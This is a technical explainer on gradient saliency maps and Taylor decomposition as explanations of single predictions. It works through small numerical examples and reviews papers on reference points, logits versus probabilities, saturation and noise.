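# Gradient saliency and Taylor decomposition as explanations of a single prediction

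## The two explanations and the mathematics they share

Gradient saliency and Taylor decomposition are two ways of explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model in terms of its input features. Gradient saliency is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, evaluated at the input. Taylor decomposition compares the input with a second input and divides the difference between the two outputs among the features. Researchers have used one or the other on image classifiers, models that predict the toxicity of drug candidates, and forecasting models in the earth sciences.

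Both explanations are local, meaning they hold for one input and may look quite different for the next. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a classifier separates a triangle of points from its surroundings. The two coordinates matter equally over the whole training set, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A ranking computed from the whole training set hides this.

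### Score and gradient

For both methods, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, …, xd), called features, and returns a single number f(x), called the score. Features can be pixel values, clinical measurements or the quantity of cement in a concrete mix. In classification, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) interprets the score as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the decision comes from comparing the score with a threshold or with the scores of the other classes.

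A classifier produces a score for each class, so explaining a prediction requires first choosing which quantity to explain. The usual choice is the logit of a class, which is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this choice. Another option is the difference between two logits, which is used to explain why one class scores above another.

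A small example will do for most of the arithmetic:

f(x1, x2) = x1² + 2·x2 − 1, at the input (3, 1)

At the input (3, 1), the score is 9 + 2 − 1 = 10. The partial derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Here the partial derivatives are 2·x1 and 2, so the gradient at the input is (6, 2). Adding 0.01 to x1 raises the score by about 0.06, and adding 0.01 to x2 raises it by 0.02.

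Baehrens and colleagues proposed this list, computed on the probability of a class, as an explanation of the classifier's decision. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the prediction, and the absolute value shows how strongly. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises most steeply. An image has one derivative per pixel (or per colour channel of each pixel), and displaying these derivatives as a picture gives a saliency map. The gradient describes the score only close to the input. At (0, 1) the derivative with respect to x1 is 0, although moving x1 from 0 to 3 adds 9 to the score. Such a flat stretch is called saturation.

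### The Taylor expansion and its remainder

At close range a smooth function is nearly a straight line, or in several dimensions a flat plane. The first-order Taylor expansion uses this to estimate the score at x from a reference point x̃ (many papers write "baseline"):

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

Each product in the sum is a first-order term, the derivative at the reference point multiplied by the feature's difference from its reference value. The remainder ε is the part of the change in score that these terms don't account for. Taylor decomposition uses the first-order terms as the features' relevances. The reference point is usually a root point, where the score is zero.

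In the example, (1, 0) is a root point, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The gradient there is (2, 2), so the first-order terms are 2·(3 − 1) = 4 for x1 and 2·(1 − 0) = 2 for x2. They add up to 6, while the difference to explain is 10. The remainder of 4 comes from the curvature of x1², which rises by 8 between x1 = 1 and x1 = 3, while its tangent at x1 = 1 rises by 4.

Relevances are complete if they sum exactly to f(x) − f(x̃), and these do not. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) leaves the remainder out of its relevances because most of the higher-order terms involve several pixels at once and are harder to divide among them. In the example, all 4 could be assigned to x1 because the formula doesn't mix the two features, but a real network rarely allows that. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead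 treats the remainder as a separate function. If an attribution rule is linear in the model, the attribution of f is the sum of the attributions of the constant f(x̃), the linear part and the remainder, and the constant contributes nothing.

Samek and colleagues infer from the product that a feature gets a large relevance only if its value differs from the reference value and the score is sensitive to it at the reference point. A dark pixel that is equally dark in the reference image gets zero relevance, however large the derivative.

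The idea came from econometrics, where the Oaxaca method splits the gap in mean earnings between two groups into a part due to their characteristics and an unexplained part. *The Taylor Decomposition* (Bazen and Joutard, 2013) showed that this method is a first-order Taylor expansion and so extended it to nonlinear models, where the expansion leaves a remainder. *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models* (Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou, 2016) eliminated the remainder by averaging the derivatives along the line between the two group means.

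Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, Σᵢ xᵢ·wᵢ + b). A ReLU network stacks layers of these units, so its score is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each piece covers a linear region, a connected set of inputs on which the gradient is constant. The remainder is zero if x and x̃ lie in the same linear region, but usually not if there are creases between them.

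### Three choices

Explanations that use first derivatives differ in where they take the derivative, what they multiply it by, and what total the results should add up to. The running example gives the following figures, with (1, 0) as the reference point for the Taylor decomposition.

| Explanation | Derivative at | Multiplier | x1 | x2 | Sum | Total to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x | none | 6 | 2 | 8 | none |
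| Squared gradient | x | the derivative itself | 36 | 4 | 40 | squared length of the gradient: 40 |
| Gradient × input | x | xᵢ | 18 | 2 | 20 | f(x) − f(0, 0) = 11 |
| Taylor decomposition | x̃ | xᵢ − x̃ᵢ | 4 | 2 | 6 | f(x) − f(x̃) = 10 |

All four put x1 ahead of x2, by factors of 2 to 9. Their totals differ more. The sum of the plain derivatives has no target value, because a sum of slopes is not an amount of score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) presents squared derivatives as the common form of sensitivity analysis. They add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the score is at the input, not how large it is. Gradient × input estimates the difference in score from the all-zero input. Here the estimate is much too large, because it applies the slope of 6, which is correct only at x1 = 3,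 to the whole range from 0 to 3.

The overshoot disappears in ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, f(t·x) = t·f(x) for any t ≥ 0, so doubling the input doubles the score. One can then move the reference point x̃ along the straight line from x towards the origin, as close to the origin as one likes, without leaving the linear region of x, so the derivative is the same at both points. The remainder is zero, and as x̃ approaches the origin, its score goes to zero and the relevances become exactly gradient × input.

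The squared gradient is also a Taylor decomposition of a sort. Montavon, Bach and colleagues obtain it by placing the reference point a tiny step downhill from the input, at x minus δ times the gradient. With δ = 0.01, the reference point in the example is (2.94, 0.98), where the score is about 9.60. The first-order terms are roughly 0.36 and 0.04, in the same proportion as the squared gradients, 36 and 4. The other 9.60 is f(x̃), which the decomposition does not distribute. The two methods therefore share their mathematics, and much of their disagreement comes from how far the reference point is from the input. Sarpong and Commey argue more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a study should report its reference along with its heatmap.

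### Two questions

The gradient at the input shows how changes to the input would change the score, while Taylor decomposition explains why the score differs from the score at a reference point. Using the example of a network that detects cars, Montavon, Samek and Müller say that sensitivity analysis explains what makes an image more or less a car, and decomposition explains what makes it a car. The second description omits the comparison. Decomposition explains what separates the image from one of the very many other images whose car score is zero.

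Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured how much the explanations differ in a small case in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as the standard example of chaos, and compared explanations at 500 states for every pairing of the three inputs with the three outputs. One group of explanations contained the plain gradient, and another contained gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. The correlation between the two groups was between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed values and at most 0.35 for absolute values. Quantities derived from the equations alone fell into the same groups, so poor training cannot account for the difference.

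That correlation is near zero partly because two of the three Lorenz variables are negative about as often as they are positive, and multiplying a derivative by a negative value reverses its sign. The figure of 0.35 is the better guide for someone who only wants a ranking, but it is still low. Higgs and colleagues did not test Taylor decomposition from a root point; the closest method in their study is gradient × input.

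### The argument against the gradient

The contrast between the two methods goes back to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). They consider a classifier whose score is positive when an image contains the structure in question, negative when it does not, and zero at maximal uncertainty. They want to know what each pixel contributes to moving the score away from zero. Earlier work had explained such classifiers using derivatives at the input, but Bach and colleagues argue that these derivatives do not serve this purpose, for two reasons.

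In general, the score f(x) and its derivative at x have no direct relationship. In the running example, replacing the −1 in the formula with −10 lowers the score at (3, 1) from 10 to 1 but leaves the gradient at (6, 2). Someone who sees only the gradient therefore cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one. ReLU networks without biases are an exception, because their score equals the sum of the gradient × input terms.

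Their other reason is that the gradient may not point along the way to a nearby root. When the score is positive, reaching a root requires lowering it, so the direction to follow is against the gradient. In the example, the root nearest to (3, 1) is about (1.29, −0.33), at a distance of 2.17. A straight line against the gradient meets its first root at about (0.72, 0.24), at a distance of 2.40. The two directions differ by about 19 degrees, which is a mild mismatch. There is no mismatch at the nearest root, because the gradient of a smooth function there lies along the line x − x̃, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues note.

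Bach and colleagues illustrate a worse case in their Figure 3. Both panels show a classifier of blue and green dots in the plane, with a dashed line for the decision boundary and a square for the input. In the left panel, arrows mark the gradient. The arrow at the square leans heavily in a direction that has little to do with the boundary, and the nearest dots of the other class lie at a very different angle. In the right panel, a triangle on the boundary marks the nearest root point. Multiplying the derivative at the triangle, feature by feature, by the difference between the square and the triangle gives a red arrow that represents the Taylor decomposition. The drawing shows that the gradient can mislead about the boundary, but not how often that happens in a trained network.

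A gradient gives only the direction of steepest increase at one point, so the text around the figure is also wrong to say that the derivative at the input "points to the nearest local optimum". Climbing to an optimum requires recomputing the gradient at every step, and the path may turn away from its initial direction or never reach an optimum. The running example has a gradient at every point but no local optimum, because its derivative with respect to x2 is 2 everywhere. The figure's caption is more careful and says the gradient only possibly points to an optimum. The objection still applies to this weaker claim, because the direction of steepest increase is not a reliable guide to the nearest root either.

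Bach and colleagues' argument rules out derivatives at the input only for their own aim, which is to explain a score relative to the set of roots. Baehrens and colleagues had a different aim. Their main application was drug discovery, where chemists look for modifications that would improve a promising compound. A chemist who wants to know which change to the compound would lower its predicted toxicity needs no root point to find out. Klaus-Robert Müller co-authored both papers without contradicting himself.

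## Computing and reading the gradient at the input

A chemist who wants to lower a compound's predicted toxicity needs the derivative of the prediction with respect to each feature of the compound. If the model is a neural network, one extra computation gives all of these derivatives. The program first runs the network on the input and stores the output of every unit. It then works backwards from the chosen score, using the chain rule at each layer to turn derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's output was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

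At the input (3, 1), the small network f = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − 2) has a score of 4, because its first unit outputs 2 and its second outputs 0. In the backward pass, the first unit contributes 2 to the derivative for x1 and −2 to the derivative for x2. The second unit contributes nothing, so the gradient is (2, −2).

The number of features hardly affects how much computation the gradient takes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, and one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to each. Changing the values one at a time would take 150,528 further runs of the network.

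Some models have no useful derivative. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, outputs the most common label among the closest training examples, and this label stays constant until it jumps. For such models, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth substitute to the model's labels and differentiated the substitute's class probability. They did the same for a support vector machine that classified handwritten digits as twos or eights, and the substitute disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits. Because the substitute is fitted only to labels, two models that agree on every label get the same explanation, even if one is much more confident than the other.

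### Signs, absolute values and squares

In the small network, the gradient is (2, −2), so raising x1 raises the score and raising x2 lowers it. Taking absolute values gives (2, 2) and squaring gives (4, 4), so both hide this difference. A chemist choosing a modification needs the sign. The sign is harder to use in a photograph, because whether brightening a pixel raises the score may depend only on whether the object is lighter than its background. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods consistently did better with absolute values.

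*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) defines the saliency map with absolute values, taking the largest of a pixel's three absolute derivatives when the image is in colour. A pixel with derivatives (5, 0, 0) gets 5 and a pixel with (3, 3, 3) gets 3, although brightening all three channels equally has a larger effect at the second pixel. Adding the absolute values would rank the second pixel higher.

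Squaring keeps the order of single features and increases the contrast between them, from 6 against 2 to 36 against 4 in the running example. But it can change the order of groups. One pixel with a derivative of 6 ranks above a patch of four pixels, each with a derivative of 2, by sum of squares (36 to 16), but below it by sum of absolute values (6 to 8). Two saliency maps computed from the same gradient can therefore highlight different regions.

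### The case for the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. They argue that the size of a pixel's weight in this model measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion around the image approximates it with a linear model that is accurate nearby. The weights of that model are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. They also interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most.

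The second reading is safer. An expansion around the image itself doesn't divide up the image's score, because every difference xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is zero and so is every first-order term, leaving the whole score in the constant f(x̃). Later descriptions have blurred this distinction. Montavon, Bach and colleagues write that Simonyan and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the image, but the published definition of the map contains only the derivative's absolute value.

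To test whether the maps find objects, Simonyan and colleagues used them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which asked for a box around the object in each photograph. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background. A colour-segmentation program then used these samples to locate the whole object. The error was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. The winner, which had training data with boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The result was partly due to the segmentation step, which they added because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

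Baehrens and colleagues could run a stricter check because chemists already know many of the substructures that make a compound cause mutations. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model that outputs class probabilities, on 2,000 compounds described by counts of 142 substructures. They computed the gradient for each of 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by their average derivative. Nine of ten known toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, which occurs in very few compounds, came 81st. Five substructures known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138, almost the lowest possible.

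The derivatives for single predictions were more informative than the averages. Epoxides, which are reactive ring structures, usually make a compound mutagenic. The derivative with respect to the epoxide feature was positive in most compounds that contained one, but in steroids it was almost always just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids.

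These results support the model and the gradient together, since a poor model would also have reduced the agreement. They also apply the gradient to larger changes than it describes exactly, because a chemist can only add a whole group, such as an epoxide, and that may be a large step. In the running example, where f = x1² + 2·x2 − 1, the gradient is almost exact for a step of 0.01, but moving x1 from 3 to 4 adds 7 instead of the predicted 6. In a ReLU network, the gradient's prediction is exact until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. When Baehrens and colleagues changed images of handwritten eights in equal steps along the direction that should turn them into twos, some never became twos.

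Computing the gradient doesn't require the user to choose a reference point, a choice that can change the result. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but gradient × input and other methods that use zero as the reference value give different maps for the two networks, because zero represents black in one and white in the other.

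A change of units does affect the gradient. If x1 in the running example is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its value becomes 30 and its derivative falls from 6 to 0.6. The derivative of x2 is still 2, so x2 now ranks first, although the prediction is the same. Baehrens and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each feature according to its spread in the training set. The problem arises with clinical measurements and concrete ingredients, which don't share a scale as pixels do.

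### Logits or probabilities

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit. With two classes, a model usually converts a single logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). By the chain rule, each derivative of the probability equals the derivative of the logit times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This factor is the same for every feature of an input, so both gradients rank the features in the same order. But it makes the probability's derivatives much smaller for a confident prediction than for an uncertain one, even if the logit is equally steep at both inputs.

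With more than two classes, the ranking can change as well. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability of class c from the logits. Rearranged, their formula is

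∂p_c/∂x = p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (∂z_c/∂x − ∂zₖ/∂x)

The probability gradient thus compares the target class with every other class, weighting each other class by its probability. Suppose a classifier assigns an image the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for car, and two input features have the following derivatives.

| Feature | Cat logit | Dog logit | Car logit | Cat logit minus dog logit | Cat probability |
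|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Pointed ears | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0.66 |

Fur ranks highest in the gradient of the cat logit, but ears rank highest by a wide margin in the gradient of the cat probability. More fur raises the dog logit as much as the cat logit, so it does little to raise the cat probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarse heatmaps from gradients at an inner layer. A Grad-CAM map of the logit may highlight regions that belong to another class, and the subtraction in the probability map removes them.

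Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to using logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. In the example, subtracting three times the fur feature from every logit lowers the fur derivatives to 0, 0 and −2. Ears now have the largest derivative for the cat logit, while the probability gradient is still 0.12 for fur and 0.66 for ears. Two networks that always give the same probabilities can therefore produce opposite rankings of the features by logit gradient, and Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit's gradient means nothing on its own.

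Still, the logit maps of real networks often look sensible. Their hypothesis is that a network's logits also contain a rough model of what typical images of each class look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that brings this model closer to the actual images. This made the gradient maps more structured and better as explanations, while training in the opposite direction made them worse. A sensible-looking logit map may therefore partly show what the network has learned about cats in general, rather than how it tells cats from dogs.

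Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities over logits. They mainly argue that training adjusts the network to the probabilities, so the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to work out how a feature affects the training loss, while logits require the gradients for all the classes. They make an exception for methods whose gradients tend to vanish, where logits may do better. For the plain gradient, this exception matters only when someone compares inputs, because a small factor common to all the features of one image doesn't change their order.

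A third option, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), avoids both problems. It increases with the probability, so its gradient ranks the features in the same order as the probability's gradient. In the example, the gradient of the log-odds is 0.5 for fur and 2.75 for ears. The logit shift does not change it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a language model's answers to its training documents, shows that the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks with 1 − p for confident predictions, while the gradient of the log-odds does not. With two classes, the log-odds is the logit.

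In the backdoor benchmark, however, results for gradient-based methods fluctuated between the two scores, and logits located the relevant region better. This doesn't contradict the algebra, because a map that includes the cat's fur may locate the animal better while explaining less of why the network chose cat over dog. The difference between the cat and dog logits is the natural score for explaining that choice.

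The choice between the probability and its logarithm as the score matters more for methods that combine gradients from many points. With the plain gradient, both scores rank the features identically, because the two gradients differ only by the factor p. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a reference point to the input. Since p changes along that line, the two averages no longer differ by a single factor and can rank the features differently. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the score among the choices a study of language models must state before its attributions can be interpreted.

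### How much of the score the squares cover

In the running example the squared derivatives add up to 40, while the score is 10, and the two numbers don't even have the same units. Montavon, Bach and colleagues' derivation of the squares shows what is missing. With the reference point a small step δ against the gradient, each feature differs from its reference value by δ times its own derivative, so its first-order term is

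∂f/∂xᵢ · (δ · ∂f/∂xᵢ) = δ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

This assumes the gradient stays constant over the step. The terms add up to 40·δ, so the share of the score they cover depends on an arbitrary step length.

| δ | Reference point | Score at the reference point | Sum of the terms | True difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (2.994, 0.998) | 9.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | (2.94, 0.98) | 9.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
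| 0.1 | (2.4, 0.8) | 6.36 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| 0.25 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.25 | 10.00 | 7.75 |

A step of 0.25 makes the terms add up to exactly 10, but the true difference is 7.75. The terms overstate it because the slope for x1 halves over the step. Montavon, Bach and colleagues conclude that only the ratios between squared derivatives are meaningful. x1 gets nine times the value of x2, but this does not mean that x1 accounts for 90% of the score.

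They also tried squared derivatives on a small network that looks for a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the correct digit, but unevenly, and a considerable amount fell on the empty border of the image. A plausible reason is that border pixels hardly vary in the training images, so training does little to remove their initial random weights. If so, the map is right about the network, since brightening a border pixel would change the score, even though no ordinary digit image contains that change.

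### Flat stretches and peaks

The score min(1, x1 + x2) rises with the sum of two features until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0), which is correct because small changes to the features don't change the score. But the gradient gives no information about where the score of 1 comes from. Setting either feature to zero leaves the score at 1, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

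Saturation is harder to notice when another feature still has a nonzero gradient, because the map is then not blank. For example, if the score is min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.01·x3, the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (0, 0, 0.01). Programs commonly rescale a saliency map so that its largest value appears at full brightness. The map would then show only x3, even though x3 contributes just 0.01 of the total score of 1.01.

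The gradient is also zero where the class probability peaks. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. They suggest looking at the second derivatives, which show that moving left or right changes the prediction but moving up or down doesn't. They admit that this fails where the probability is completely flat. It also fails in ReLU networks, because all second derivatives are zero inside a linear region.

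Far from the training data, a gradient can be nonzero and still mislead. The probability predicted by Baehrens and colleagues' Gaussian process classifier returns to 0.5 there. If the model places an input near the edge of the data in the negative class, moving away from all known examples raises the probability of the positive class towards 0.5, so the gradient points away from the positive examples. The gradient's tiny length is a sign of this problem, unless someone has rescaled the vector.

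An anomaly detector's score has peaks where an explanation would be useful. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) studies one-class models, which learn only from normal examples and give higher scores to inputs that resemble them less. The gradient vanishes between modes, the regions where normal examples cluster. Suppose the normal examples cluster around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the score is the negative logarithm of the summed similarities to the two centres, where the similarity to a centre at distance r is e^(−r²/2). The point (0, 1) is unusual mainly because of x1, which differs from its value at either centre by 3, while x2 differs by only 1. But the gradient there is (0, 1). Decreasing x1 moves the point closer to one cluster and farther from the other, and the two effects on the score cancel, so the gradient attributes the score entirely to x2.

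Kauffmann and colleagues point out another weakness of the gradient when the score is the distance to a normal example. Distance grows at a constant rate, so an input ten times as far away in the same direction gets the same gradient. An operator who sees only the map can't tell a slight anomaly from an extreme one. This is the same argument that Bach and colleagues make, but here the size of the score is what the operator most needs to know.

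### Noise

Saliency maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots, and a simple function shows how this can happen. The score x + 0.01·sin(1000·x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000·x), swings between −9 and 11. Moving x by about 0.003 can take the derivative from one extreme to the other. A deep ReLU network has very many creases, and the gradient can jump at each of them while the score barely changes. Researchers call gradients shattered when those at neighbouring inputs have almost nothing in common.

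SmoothGrad is a remedy that does not change the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removes the ripple and leaves a derivative of almost exactly 1. The result is the average slope around the input rather than the slope at the input, and the user has to choose how large an area to average over. This choice also matters when the function saturates. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the averaged gradient at practically zero. With 0.5, about 8% of the copies fall on the sloping part, and the average becomes roughly (0.08, 0.08).

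Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the training instead. They begin with a single-layer network and show that the gradient can change between two nearby inputs by at most the product of three quantities: the largest curvature of the layer's output function, the squared length of its weights, and the distance between the inputs. This gives no limit for a ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero, so the evidence for their method comes from the experiments.

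The first ingredient is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible. The second is a filter that blurs the outputs of an early layer. Bhusal and colleagues compared three versions of each network on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. Adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels, raising concentration on a 0-to-1 scale from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a set of larger ones. It also made the maps more stable when random noise was added to the images, and the blur helped further. The drawbacks are lower accuracy and worse output stability, which measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's outputs (lower is better).

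| Images | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
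| ImageNette | Output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The blur restores some of the output stability lost through adversarial training, but ordinary training still has the best value on all three datasets. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points on two datasets and by almost 30 on the third. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from blurred adversarial training as more sufficient and trustworthy. But those maps explain a different, less accurate network. Someone explaining a prediction that an existing model has already made can average that model's gradients, but can't retrain the model and present the new map as an explanation of the old prediction.

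## Choosing the reference point

In Taylor decomposition, changing the reference point can reverse the ranking of the features. Montavon, Bach and colleagues illustrate a good choice with a photograph of a building among trees. Their reference point is the same photograph with the building blurred. The two images differ only at the building, so the trees and the sky get no relevance.

The reference point, such as a blurred copy of the input photograph, should lack the evidence for the prediction, so that its score is zero. It should match the input in everything else, because any feature that differs can receive relevance. It should also be a plausible input, since training puts few constraints on how a network behaves on implausible ones. Finally, it should lie close to the input, or the first-order expansion will be inaccurate.

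These demands conflict. Removing a building changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and a deep network's score is rarely close to linear over such a distance. A point much closer to the photograph may have a score of zero and still show the building. Covering the building with a grey rectangle removes the evidence, but few training photographs contain grey rectangles. Samek and colleagues add that a deep network's score combines the effects of units that respond to many inputs with those of units that respond to only a few. This makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a root point from which a linear expansion gives the full score.

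### Searching for a root

One procedure looks for the root nearest to the input x. It minimises the squared distance ‖ξ − x‖² over all points ξ that satisfy f(ξ) = 0 and are valid inputs, which for an image means that every pixel lies between black and white. For most networks no formula gives the solution, so the search has to move ξ step by step and evaluate the network each time. Montavon and colleagues warn that this is slow and may fail. The search can stop at a root that is closer than the roots around it but not the closest overall.

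Bach and colleagues propose a line search between x and another example from the data whose score has the opposite sign. If the score is continuous, it must cross zero somewhere on the straight line between the two points, and repeatedly halving the interval finds a crossing.

In the running example, f = x1² + 2·x2 − 1, the input (3, 1) scores 10 and the point (1, −1) scores −2. Their midpoint (2, 0) scores 3, so there is a root between (2, 0) and (1, −1). The next midpoint, (1.5, −0.5), scores 0.25, and further halving leads to a root at about (1.45, −0.55).

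Each example of the opposite sign gives one root. Bach and colleagues suggest keeping the root with the smallest remainder or averaging over several roots with small remainders. The relevances should be averaged rather than the roots themselves, because the average of two roots is usually not a root. In the running example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both roots, but the score halfway between them is −1.

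### Three roots of one function

The running example has infinitely many roots, which form a curve in the plane. Three of them give the following decompositions of the score of 10.

| Root point | Distance from (3, 1) | Gradient at the root | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.24 | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (0, 0.5) | 3.04 | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.29, −0.33), the nearest root | 2.17 | (2.58, 2) | 4.41 | 2.66 | 7.07 |

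The root (0, 0.5) reverses the ranking, because the derivative of x1² is zero at x1 = 0 and x1 therefore receives no relevance. Saturation can thus affect Taylor decomposition too, at the reference point instead of the input.

The nearest root covers the most of the score in this table, but a more distant root can cover more. The root (3, −4) is more than twice as far away, at a distance of 5, yet its relevances of 0 and 10 add up exactly to the score, because this root leaves x1 unchanged and the score is linear in x2. Someone who followed the advice to minimise the remainder would choose this root and conclude that x1 contributes nothing. At (−1, 0), the relevance of x1 is even −8.

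### Why the nearest root gives no negative relevance

For a smooth score, the roots near x̃ normally form a curve, or a surface when there are more than two features. Moving along this surface keeps the score at zero, so the gradient at x̃ is perpendicular to it. If x̃ is the root nearest to x, the line from x̃ to x is also perpendicular to the surface, because otherwise moving x̃ slightly along the surface would bring it closer to x.

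The difference x − x̃ is therefore parallel to the gradient at x̃:

xᵢ − x̃ᵢ = λ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃)

Suppose the score at x is positive. It must then be positive all the way from x̃ to x, since a crossing in between would be a closer root. The score rises on leaving x̃ towards x, so λ is positive. Substituting the difference into the first-order term gives

Rᵢ = λ · (∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃))²

The relevances can't be negative, because squares can't be. In the running example λ is about 0.665, and multiplying it by 2.58² and 2² gives the 4.41 and 2.66 in the table. The relevances are proportional to squared derivatives, as in sensitivity analysis, except that the derivatives are taken at the root.

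The argument requires a nonzero gradient at the root. Montavon and colleagues define the score as a quantity that can't fall below zero, such as the amount of an object in an image. If such a score is smooth, every root is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and all the relevances vanish. In their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, they replaced the exact root with the nearest point scoring below 10% of the input's score. This avoids the minimum but leaves up to a tenth of the score outside the comparison. The resulting maps were mostly positive and concentrated on the correct digit, although the relevances added up to much less than the score.

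Whether a lack of negative relevance is desirable depends on the question being asked. For example, the linear score 3·x1 − x2 equals 5 at the input (2, 1). The nearest root is (0.5, 1.5), which gives relevances of 4.5 and 0.5. The origin is also a root, and it gives relevances of 6 and −1. Both pairs sum to 5, so approximation error doesn't explain why the relevance of x2 changes sign. It changes because the input has more x2 than the origin, which lowers the score, but less than the nearest root, where x2 was raised to help bring the score down to zero.

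Montavon and colleagues want relevances to be positive because they assume the model contains no contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues want negative relevances to mark evidence against the class. They also recommend a nearby root, but when the score is smooth and is positive at the input, the nearest root never gives negative relevances.

### Roots that nobody can see

In deep image networks, the nearest root may look exactly like the input. Samek and colleagues show a reference image that is an adversarial example, with no meaningful visible difference from the original but a drastically different score.

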